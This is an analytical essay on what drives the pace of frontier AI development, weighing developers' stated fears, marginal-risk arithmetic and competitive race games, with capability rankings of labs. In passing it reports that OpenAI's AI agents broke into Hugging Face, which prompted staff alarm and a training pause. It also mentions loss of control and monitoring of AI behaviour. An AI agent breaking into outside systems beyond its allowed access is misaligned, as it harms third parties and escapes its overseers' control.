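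The gap between models can be narrower in a dangerous skill than it is overall. In August 2025 OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding the closed model at that point would have kept very little of this knowledge from anyone.

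These replies support the weak version much more than the strong one. An open-weight release can determine when everyone gets access to a capability and which safeguards still matter, but a developer can't overtake the leader by copying it.

Copying also makes a follower dependent on what the leader releases. Suppose a follower would need 12 months to match the leader's new model by itself, but only four months after its release if it can learn from that model. If the leader releases immediately, the follower catches up in month 4, and the lead looks like four months. If the leader holds the model back for eight months, the follower catches up in month 12. The leader could therefore wait nearly a year before the follower overtook it. A follower that works independently and is four months behind would catch up in four months whether or not the leader released its model. The published lags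 don't distinguish between the two kinds of follower, so leaders may have more time than those figures suggest.

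## The case that the most worried developers set the pace

Several founders of the leading AI companies gave their fear of AI as a reason to build it. The argument that the least worried developer sets the pace assumes that people who fear AI hold back. If fear instead makes capable people build sooner, the most worried developers could be in front.

### What the founders said

The best-documented case is OpenAI. In his February 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman wrote that a superhuman machine probably wouldn't hate people but might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He also wrote that surviving the development of such a machine "may not be possible".

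Three months later Altman emailed Elon Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and in June he described its mission as creating "the first general AI", with safety as a "first-class requirement". The emails came out through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Another email, which OpenAI published itself, contains a plan for a bylaw requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

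Fear of a rival also made OpenAI's founders spend more. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised its founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told co-founder Greg Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people.

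These emails are better evidence of motive than a press release, though Altman was also courting a donor he knew was afraid of AI. Much of the fear was about who would control the technology. Musk objected to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The public announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted, mentioned the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". It argued for a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman later listed the dangers as AI with badly specified goals, malicious people taking over a deployed system, and an economy that grows without improving human lives.

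DeepMind's founders were worried too, but the evidence that worry led them to start the company is weaker. Co-founder Shane Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after DeepMind began, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. Google agreed to set up a safety and ethics review board when it bought the company for about $500 million in 2014. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up the timing and risks of human-level AI with people to see how comfortable they were with these ideas. Just before DeepMind began, he had suggested backing several promising teams, developing general safety ideas in the background, and concentrating on safety once one team made serious progress.

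Anthropic's founders wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that they started the company because they expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and weren't confident that it would go well. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. In its founding announcement, the company called safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of the time and said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Musk supported the call for a pause in 2023, but by July of that year he had launched xAI and was competing with Altman to build superintelligence, as Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune.

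### Why fear might lead someone to build

Dario Amodei gave his fullest account of the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking roughly ten times as fast as everyone else, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He considers what would happen if they turned hostile, helped terrorists, or served a dictator. He doesn't think disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and he calls humanity's odds good if people act decisively and carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

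Near the end, he explains why he doesn't propose stopping. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company refuses to build it, others will build it "nearly as fast". Even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to persuade or compel them to stop. He concludes that stopping, or even slowing down substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He would instead deny those countries advanced chips for a few years and let the democracies use the extra time to build more carefully.

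Anthropic drew the conclusion about its own role five days earlier in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. The constitution calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. Amodei reports that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles.

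*Core views on AI safety* also gives a scientific reason for building large models. Some dangers may appear only when systems approach human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models. Researchers need to see how those techniques change as models grow, and if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. This is a good reason to stay close to the frontier but a weaker one to lead it, since a company three months behind could run most of the same experiments.

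Amodei's claim that nobody can stop the technology is the part of the argument that most needs defending. He is sceptical of people who predict from first principles how AI systems will behave, but he seems much surer of how rival governments would respond to an offer that nobody has seriously made. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei essentially commits himself to racing because others will go ahead regardless. Amodei could answer that AI's economic and military value makes restraint less likely than it was for most past technologies. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

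### The arithmetic of marginal risk

The safety case for building depends on marginal risk, the risk a developer's action adds to what would exist anyway, which can be negative. Suppose a developer estimates a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if a rival leads and a 20 percent chance if it leads itself. By its own estimates, building lowers the risk by five percentage points. If the catastrophe is human extinction, building saves an expected 400 million lives out of eight billion. A developer that puts both chances at 2 percent has no safety reason to build, though it may still build to make money or cure diseases.

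The simple rule behind the unilateralist's curse compares the total risk with the benefit. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 10, it tells a developer to stop at any risk above 10 percent. The marginal rule compares the two risks with each other, so a developer goes ahead if

B + (p_rival − p_own) × L > 0,

where B is the benefit it gets from building, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and the two probabilities are the risk if a rival leads and the risk if it leads itself. At 25 and 20 percent, with a loss of 10, the safety term is worth 0.5. The developer should therefore build even if B is zero.

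The table applies both rules to four invented developers. The two in the middle believe that their own leadership would cut the risk by a fifth.

| Developer | Risk if a rival leads | Risk if it leads | Simple rule | Safety reason to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried | 2% | 2% | Build | None |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | Stop | 5 points |
| Very worried | 50% | 40% | Stop | 10 points |
| Expects almost certain disaster | 95% | 95% | Stop | None |

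Here the very worried developer has twice as strong a safety reason to build as the worried one, so a higher estimate of the risk can make a company build faster. Tan's model of the race produces a similar result. In the simple model, a higher estimate can only make a developer more reluctant.

The effect disappears among people who think nobody can make the technology safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* describes a pessimistic scenario where safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should develop very advanced AI. The company's job would then be to prove the danger and raise the alarm. People who put the chance of disaster above 90 percent mostly campaign against building superintelligence, which fits the last row.

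New evidence of danger can give a worried developer reason to speed up or to stop. If it raises the developer's risk estimate for rivals' systems from 25 to 35 percent and for its own from 20 to 30 percent, the gap is still five points and the safety reason to build is unchanged. If only the estimate for rivals rises, the gap grows to 15 points and the developer should hurry. It has a safety reason to stop only if its own system starts to look more dangerous than a rival's, for example at 27 percent against 25.

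This argument assumes that someone else will build the system anyway. Suppose holding back has some chance, s, of stopping the race, which would lower the risk to 5 percent. The expected risk of holding back is then 25 − 20s percent, which equals 20 percent when s is one in four. A developer that cares only about safety should hold back if it thinks its chance of stopping the race is better than one in four. Amodei's answer depends on that chance being small, and for one company acting alone it is probably below one in four. Several leading companies and a government acting together might have a much better chance.

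### What a new competitor costs

Founding a careful company also adds a competitor, which may speed up the others. The arithmetic so far leaves out this effect and treats the new company as certain to lead. Suppose it has only a one-in-four chance of leading. The expected reduction in risk is then 1.25 points, a quarter of the five points if it were certain to lead. If its arrival also brings powerful AI forward by a year, and each year of preparation would have cut the risk by two points, founding the company raises the risk by 0.75 points overall.

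The effect on rivals is hard to measure, but the OpenAI emails show it happening. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind and spent more to catch up, and Altman believed DeepMind was about to spend more to lure away OpenAI's recruits. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complains that Anthropic's essay doesn't discuss how the company will affect other labs, or the financial incentives pushing its founders, funders and staff to accelerate.

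Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in the essay, saying it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. That was real restraint, but it did not become a lasting policy of staying behind, and Anthropic now shares the lead. Critics say its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier.

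A new developer accelerates its rivals, which is a stronger argument against founding a company than against keeping one open. By the time the company reaches the front, that acceleration has already happened, and its chance of leading may be one in two instead of one in four. Closing it would not recover the lost time, and its researchers might join less careful companies. The strategy is therefore hard to reverse, because the reasons for continuing get stronger as the company succeeds, whether or not founding it was a mistake.

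### Who counts as careful

In January 2016 Demis Hassabis told Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research "may increase the risk to the world". His email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In that essay's parable, people try to prevent a monopoly on atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building them, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. In response to the email, Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI would share less as AI came closer. Hassabis and OpenAI's founders each thought the other side was being reckless. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build a company more focused on safety, and Sutskever left to found another.

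These founders can't all be right that the world is safer if their own company leads. If four equally careful companies each believe that their leadership would lower the risk from 25 to 20 percent, all four will race, even though the risk is the same whichever one leads. Founders probably tend to overrate their own company's care, since people know their own good intentions better than a rival's and like to think well of their own work. If so, this is another form of the unilateralist's curse, because the developer that most overrates its own care has the strongest reason to enter the race.

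A leader's caution doesn't make its rivals careful. Amodei writes that the worst companies "can still be a danger to everyone" even if the best have excellent practices, and that competition will make it harder to focus on the risks. A careful leader reduces the danger from a reckless follower only if it uses its lead to build defences or persuades others to copy its safeguards.

External testing would make a company's opinion of its own care matter less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Governments could then block releases that present unacceptable risks. He compares this to the regulation of aircraft. The proposal would bind Anthropic and its competitors, but it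 mainly concerns release, so a company could still race to build a more capable model for its own use.

Jacob Coxon's charge that his former employers are gambling with people's lives holds even if a company's estimates are right. A developer that lowers the risk from 25 to 20 percent is still taking part in something it thinks has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, and most of the people exposed never agreed to it. Amodei could reply that they would face a greater risk if Anthropic quit. That answers the objection about consequences, but most of them still have not consented.

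### Zuckerberg's question

In his August manifesto, which Platformer quotes, Mark Zuckerberg asked why people who expect AI to take over most work and make humans matter much less would "rush to build that future". Marginal risk is a reasonable answer if the fear is extinction, because a careful developer might build a system that doesn't kill people when a careless developer would build one that does.

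It is a much weaker answer to the fears Zuckerberg named. A careful company's obedient, well-tested system could replace an accountant just as easily as a careless company's system could. Amodei says AI companies can encourage customers to use AI to do more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs, but he expects the market to do both eventually and thinks this encouragement may only delay the cuts. A developer that expects 50 percent job losses whether it or a rival leads has no protective reason to hurry, just like the unworried developer in the table.

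Even if a developer must stay at the frontier to do any good there, it may not need to rush to advance the frontier as fast as it can. Amodei's reason for speed is the race with authoritarian countries, which he wants the democracies to win "comfortably" while taking more care. The speed needed depends on how large the democracies' lead is, and a company that wants to keep selling its products has an incentive to guess that the lead is small.

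### What the view predicts

If worry drives development, then among companies with similar money and chips, the most worried should reach new capabilities first. Whether they should also release them first is less clear, because a worried leader might hold a model back, as Anthropic did in 2022, but also needs revenue to stay ahead.

Greater worry alone shouldn't slow these companies. When Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here", he asked for binding rules on every developer and did not announce that Anthropic would slow down. The marginal rule predicts this response from someone who thinks the danger has grown no matter which company leads. It predicts a slowdown when a company comes to fear its own model specifically, or when it expects rivals to stop too. If worried companies regularly slowed down because of general fears while their rivals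 carried on, that would count against the view.

An early belief that AI will become powerful can lead people both to fear it and to invest in it, so finding worried companies in front would not prove that worry put them there. Several of Anthropic's founders worked out in 2019 how predictably AI systems improve with more data and computing power, and their team then led the training of GPT-3. That discovery could explain both their alarm and their head start. A better test of worry's effect would compare developers who expected powerful AI equally soon but disagreed about how dangerous it would be.

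## The case that competition sets the pace whatever anyone believes

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Three days earlier OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards human-level AI. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day of the warning the company also reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday.

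A third view is that revenue, investors and fear of rivals set the industry's pace, which would explain why such warnings change so little. On this view, the pace would be much the same whether every leader put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent or 25 percent.

### Why leaders say they can't slow down alone

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said he wished Demis Hassabis were right that powerful AI was five to ten years away. His own guess was one or two years. The moderator replied that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If America stopped selling China chips, he said, only the competition between him and Hassabis would remain, and he was "very confident" they could work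 that out.

Hassabis also thought a slightly slower pace might be good, but said it would require coordination. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he said "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

Pachocki makes the same argument about companies. A developer that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't, he says in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026). Axios reported that the employees who signed the July statement blamed "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman has been less explicit, telling reporters that month that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". In June he and Pachocki had called for an international organisation that would slow frontier development so that safety work could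 keep up, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Keep Warning About a Future They’re Building* (2026).

Some officials apply the same reasoning to countries. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this kind of reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

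These statements are also convenient for the people who make them. One criticism of the July statement listed by The AI Daily Brief was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The leaders also disagree about the obstacle to slowing down. If it is only China, as Amodei suggested, American companies could agree among themselves to slow down and give up part of their lead, which Hassabis put at a matter of months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). The July signatories thought each company was under pressure, as well as each country.

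### How strong the commercial pressure is

In *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Amodei admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. He said in February that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Fortune quoted that remark alongside the resignation letter of safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Jacob Coxon and the employees who spoke to Mills in November feared the same pressure.

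By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly. Mowshowitz also understands Anthropic to be claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the development that most worries many of its staff.

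However, the company has enough money to afford a delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. Its revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, and if a three-month delay cost it one more quarter of growth at that rate, it would lose about $7.6 billion of sales in that quarter. The greater danger is that customers move to a rival and stay there. Investors in other companies also have a stake. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

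### Two companies with the same estimate

A simple game shows how competition can produce a race even when companies agree about the risk. Two companies can each slow down or press on. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent if both slow down, 15 percent if only one presses on, and 20 percent if both do. They compete for a market worth 10, which they split equally if they go at the same speed. A company that presses on alone takes 9 and leaves its rival 1. Each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 20, so its payoff is its share of the market minus 20 times the chance of catastrophe.

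| | B slows down | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| A presses on | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by pressing on. A gets 6 instead of 4 if B slows down, and 1 instead of −2 if B presses on. B faces the same choice, so both press on and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each by slowing down together. They have added 15 percentage points of risk and still split the market equally. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which all companies invest less in safety than they would like and keep much the same positions in the race.

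The unilateralist's curse needs estimates that differ but no selfish motive, whereas this dilemma needs a selfish motive but no difference in estimates.

Beliefs still matter in this game if they are extreme enough. If both companies raise all three estimates in proportion, then once their estimate of the risk from a full race passes 40 percent, each prefers to slow down if it trusts the other to do so, but keeps racing if it doesn't. Above 80 percent, each slows down whatever the other does. These thresholds also depend on how bad the companies consider a catastrophe to be. If they counted it as a loss of 100 instead of 20, the thresholds would fall to 8 and 16 percent, and both companies would slow down at their original estimates. The view that competition sets the pace therefore best describes companies that ignore most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

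A desire to win can lead a company to cut safety even if a catastrophe would destroy everything the company values. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each team chooses a level of safety (the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins). Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e, called enmity, is how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

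Suppose two equally capable teams both choose a safety level of 0.9, and then one cuts its level to 0.8 and so wins for certain. With full enmity, the cut raises that team's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.8. With no enmity, the cut lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, because the team would have been just as happy for its rival to win. The cut raises the team's expected payoff once enmity exceeds about 0.22, which is a fairly mild preference for winning.

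### An experiment with identical risks

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game of this kind in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, which was the same for both players in a pair. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, notes that unsafe development yields a higher payoff within any single round whatever the opponent does.

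The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when their opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

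This is decent evidence that rivals' behaviour affects how much risk people take, though Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about risk don't matter. Risks of 60 and 90 percent are both very high, and someone willing to gamble at one may well gamble at the other. The setback also hit only a winner, whereas everyone would suffer from an AI catastrophe.

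### How to tell belief from incentive

If competition sets the pace, a change in a leader's beliefs should not affect what the company does unless its rivals or the rules change too. The table compares this prediction with those of the other two views.

| What happens | Least worried set the pace | Most worried set the pace | Competition sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader grows more worried about AI in general | That company slows, and a less worried one goes ahead | Same speed or faster | Same speed |
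| The least worried developer becomes as worried as the rest | The industry slows | Same speed or faster | Same speed |
| A close rival drops out, and beliefs stay the same | Slower only if that rival was the least worried | The leader may take more care | The leader slows |
| Two companies have similar finances but different beliefs | The less worried one is faster | The more worried one is faster | Both go at the same speed |

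Pachocki's September warning doesn't help us choose between the second and third views, because a worried leader who carries on is consistent with both. He also isn't the chief executive, and his estimate may have been just as high a year earlier. If a company slowed down after a scare while its rivals and the rules stayed the same, that would be evidence against the competition view. OpenAI seems to have done this when it paused some model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, although it may also have feared lawsuits or new regulation.

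Rules, by contrast, should change conduct even if nobody's beliefs change. In the two-company game, a penalty of more than 3 for pressing on would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. Companies really caught in this dilemma should therefore welcome a rule that binds them all. Amodei's second essay on pacing, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, proposes laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Pachocki has proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

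Such limits need a measure that each company can check in its rivals. Pachocki suggests basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a fragment of text), with lower scores being better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, the second model's score is a third lower on the logarithmic scale Pachocki uses. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic adds that companies could game the measure, and Anthropic prefers to compare several measures.

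OpenAI's lobbying fits the dilemma less well. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Audits would bind its American competitors too, so a company that only feared losing ground to them should have little reason to object. OpenAI might still worry about Chinese developers, or dislike being audited. It says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

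### Companies that behaved differently

Competition alone doesn't easily explain why companies in the same industry have made quite different choices, some of them costly. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's models across the federal government in February 2026, and that the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. According to the website Frontier Voices, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to work entirely outside commercial pressure.

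Differences in market position may explain some of this. Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it recruit and sets its products apart, so it has more to lose than most rivals if it abandons a public principle. Safe Superintelligence can hardly face the same pressure as a company that has to pay for $800 billion of computing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the effect of competition. For example, a company selling to hospitals may win customers by testing its models more thoroughly.

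I find this reply reasonable for Safe Superintelligence but less convincing for the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic warned in its own filing that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, so refusing doesn't look like an obvious way to make money. But the dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the models, not how fast Anthropic would build them. A company might turn down a contract on principle and still be unwilling to let a rival overtake it.

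The reply could also explain any difference in conduct after the fact, because no two companies have exactly the same position. To be testable, it has to predict which positions lead to which conduct. The experiment suggests one prediction, that companies take more risks when they fall behind. If so, a careful company that loses its lead should become less careful, even if its chief executive's estimate of the risk stays the same.

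## Whether the developers in front are the least worried

Anthropic and OpenAI are in front, and their staff signed the July 2026 statement at the highest rates. Meta and xAI were about seven months behind them in July, although one of those two is probably the least worried developer. Mark Zuckerberg plays down the usual fears more than most heads of large developers, and no xAI staff signed the statement. The strong version of the unilateralist's curse predicts instead that the least worried developer will reach each new capability first.

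### How the index measures capability

No single test can compare AI models over several years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by fitting one statistical model to the results of many tests at once. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

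1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 154 should score about 23 percent and a model at 174 about 94 percent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130, both would score above 99 percent, so their scores would give almost no evidence of which is better. The index therefore gives more weight to benchmarks on which models' scores still differ.

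Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it.

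A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and scores shift a little whenever new results come in. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them to well-known benchmarks more aggressively, in which case these models are further behind than their scores show.

### Capability beside worry

The table sets each developer's latest available score beside the statements of its leaders and the signatures of its staff.

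| Developer | Score in 2026 | Leaders' worry | Staff's worry | Do the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 174 (November) | High; Amodei said 25% | Highest; 9.8% signed in July | Yes |
| OpenAI | About level with Anthropic (November) | Mixed; Altman gives no figure | Second; 3.3% signed | Roughly |
| Google | 166 (October) | Mixed; Hassabis sounds more worried than Pichai | Third; 1.9% signed | Roughly |
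| Moonshot | 157 (July) | No traceable statement | No count | Unknown |
| Alibaba | 156 (August) | Leaders rarely address extreme risk | No count in July | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 154 (July) | Leader rarely speaks in public | No count in July | Unknown |
| Meta | 154 (July) | Low; Zuckerberg fears centralisation more | 62 signed in an early count, rate unknown | Unclear |
| xAI | 154 (July) | High; Musk said 10–20% | Conspicuously absent in July | No |
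| Z.ai | 152 (June) | High; chief executive signed the call for a prohibition | No count | Unknown |

The lower six scores date from the summer, when the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored about 162. Those developers were therefore 5 to 10 points behind the front at the time, not the 17 to 22 the table seems to show. Most of them have probably improved since.

Which of the top two developers leads depends on the subject. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Their successors are so close that neither company is clearly ahead.

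The order below the top two is also uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own set of tests, ranked Meta third in September, followed by xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. That was before Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which brought it close to the front in October. Both rankings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, so comparing rank with worry is much more reliable for those two than for the other developers.

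### Why this counts against the strong version

This ranking counts against the strong version only if the less worried developers had similar resources. Meta and xAI had the money. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and according to Second Thoughts, only they, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been able to spend that much by spring 2026. xAI built two gigantic data centres in record time, then handed one to Anthropic because xAI could not use it.

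Computing power alone doesn't explain xAI's position either. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, imply that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but GPT-5, released a month later, scored about 3 points higher. Chinese developers have fewer chips, so their position behind the leaders is weak evidence about the effect of worry.

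But developers need good leaders and staff as well as money and chips. Second Thoughts blames Meta's results on dysfunction and turnover among its leaders, and notes that important staff keep leaving xAI. It attributes the success of Anthropic and OpenAI to a strong start that attracted investment, customers and talented people, which led to further success. If that is right, worrying about risk didn't hold these two companies back, though it may not have helped them either.

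The index's history gives only limited support to the view that worry drives development. Of the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. So Anthropic, which shows the most worry, spent most of that period behind a less worried company. It was usually close behind. On 5 February 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models, and Anthropic's scored about one point lower. Anthropic may also have had better models than it released.

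Even the match between worry and capability in late 2026 could easily be luck. If the two were unrelated, the two American developers with the most worried staff would still take the top two of five places in capability one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI are also closer to one observation than two, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the companies share early research and some of the same fears. The match disappears if worry is measured by the percentages leaders give for catastrophic risk, which make Anthropic and xAI the most worried developers.

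The evidence therefore shows only that a worried company can reach the front and that a rich company with less worry can fail to. Five companies are too few to show whether greater worry makes a developer faster.

### Whether being ahead makes people worried

The people who work with the strongest unreleased models may be worried because of what they have seen. Their worry would then be a result of their developer's lead rather than one of its causes.

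Some OpenAI staff described this kind of change in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. In comments Mowshowitz collected, Geoff Penington said he used to wish that large improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought. In November, employees at both leading companies gave similar reasons for fearing the newest internal models.

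Altman was writing about extinction before OpenAI existed, and Anthropic's founders gave the danger of AI as a reason for starting the company. Being ahead can't have caused these founders' fears, though it may have strengthened them.

Access to strong models also doesn't explain well why Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. OpenAI set most of the capability records over the previous two years, and its own agents carried out the attack. If frightening experience were the main cause, its staff should have been at least as worried. One possible reply is that Anthropic's engineers had seen a more capable model, because they had spent months with Claude Mythos, which outsiders could use only for cybersecurity. But Anthropic has also attracted people who were worried before they arrived. Access more plausibly explains why staff at both companies signed at higher rates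 than Google's.

Reverse causation could distort the test, because a company might race ahead while it is optimistic and become alarmed only afterwards. A ranking from late 2026 would then show a worried leader even though optimism had put it there. OpenAI partly fits this account, since it set most of the records in 2025, when Altman's public tone was much softer than it had been ten years earlier. Anthropic does not fit it. There is also no sign that Meta and xAI were more worried than OpenAI in 2025, yet neither led. Reverse causation therefore weakens the evidence against the strong version, but the evidence still counts against it.

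Mantell and Stewart found that Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the front in October than at any time since February. If working near the front makes people worried, Google's signing rate should move towards OpenAI's on a second statement with the same wording. The comparison would have to account for new hires and any public scare that affected everyone.

### Who gives away the weights

Ranking developers by whether they release open weights changes the order. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of any Claude model, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all published the weights of leading models. Several other companies publish the weights of smaller or older models and keep their best ones closed.

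*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a proprietary model on public sale had matched its score and the day its weights became public. The table applies the same method to Epoch AI's scores, using each model's release date and rounding each lag to the nearest month.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Months behind at release | The developer's other models |
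|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 (235 billion parameters) | 3 | Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max are closed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 (2.8 trillion) | 4 | Later flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also open |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 7 | Later flagship, GLM-5.3, is also open |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 (about 120 billion) | 8 | Strongest models are closed |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 9 | Earlier flagships, R1 and V3.2, are also open |
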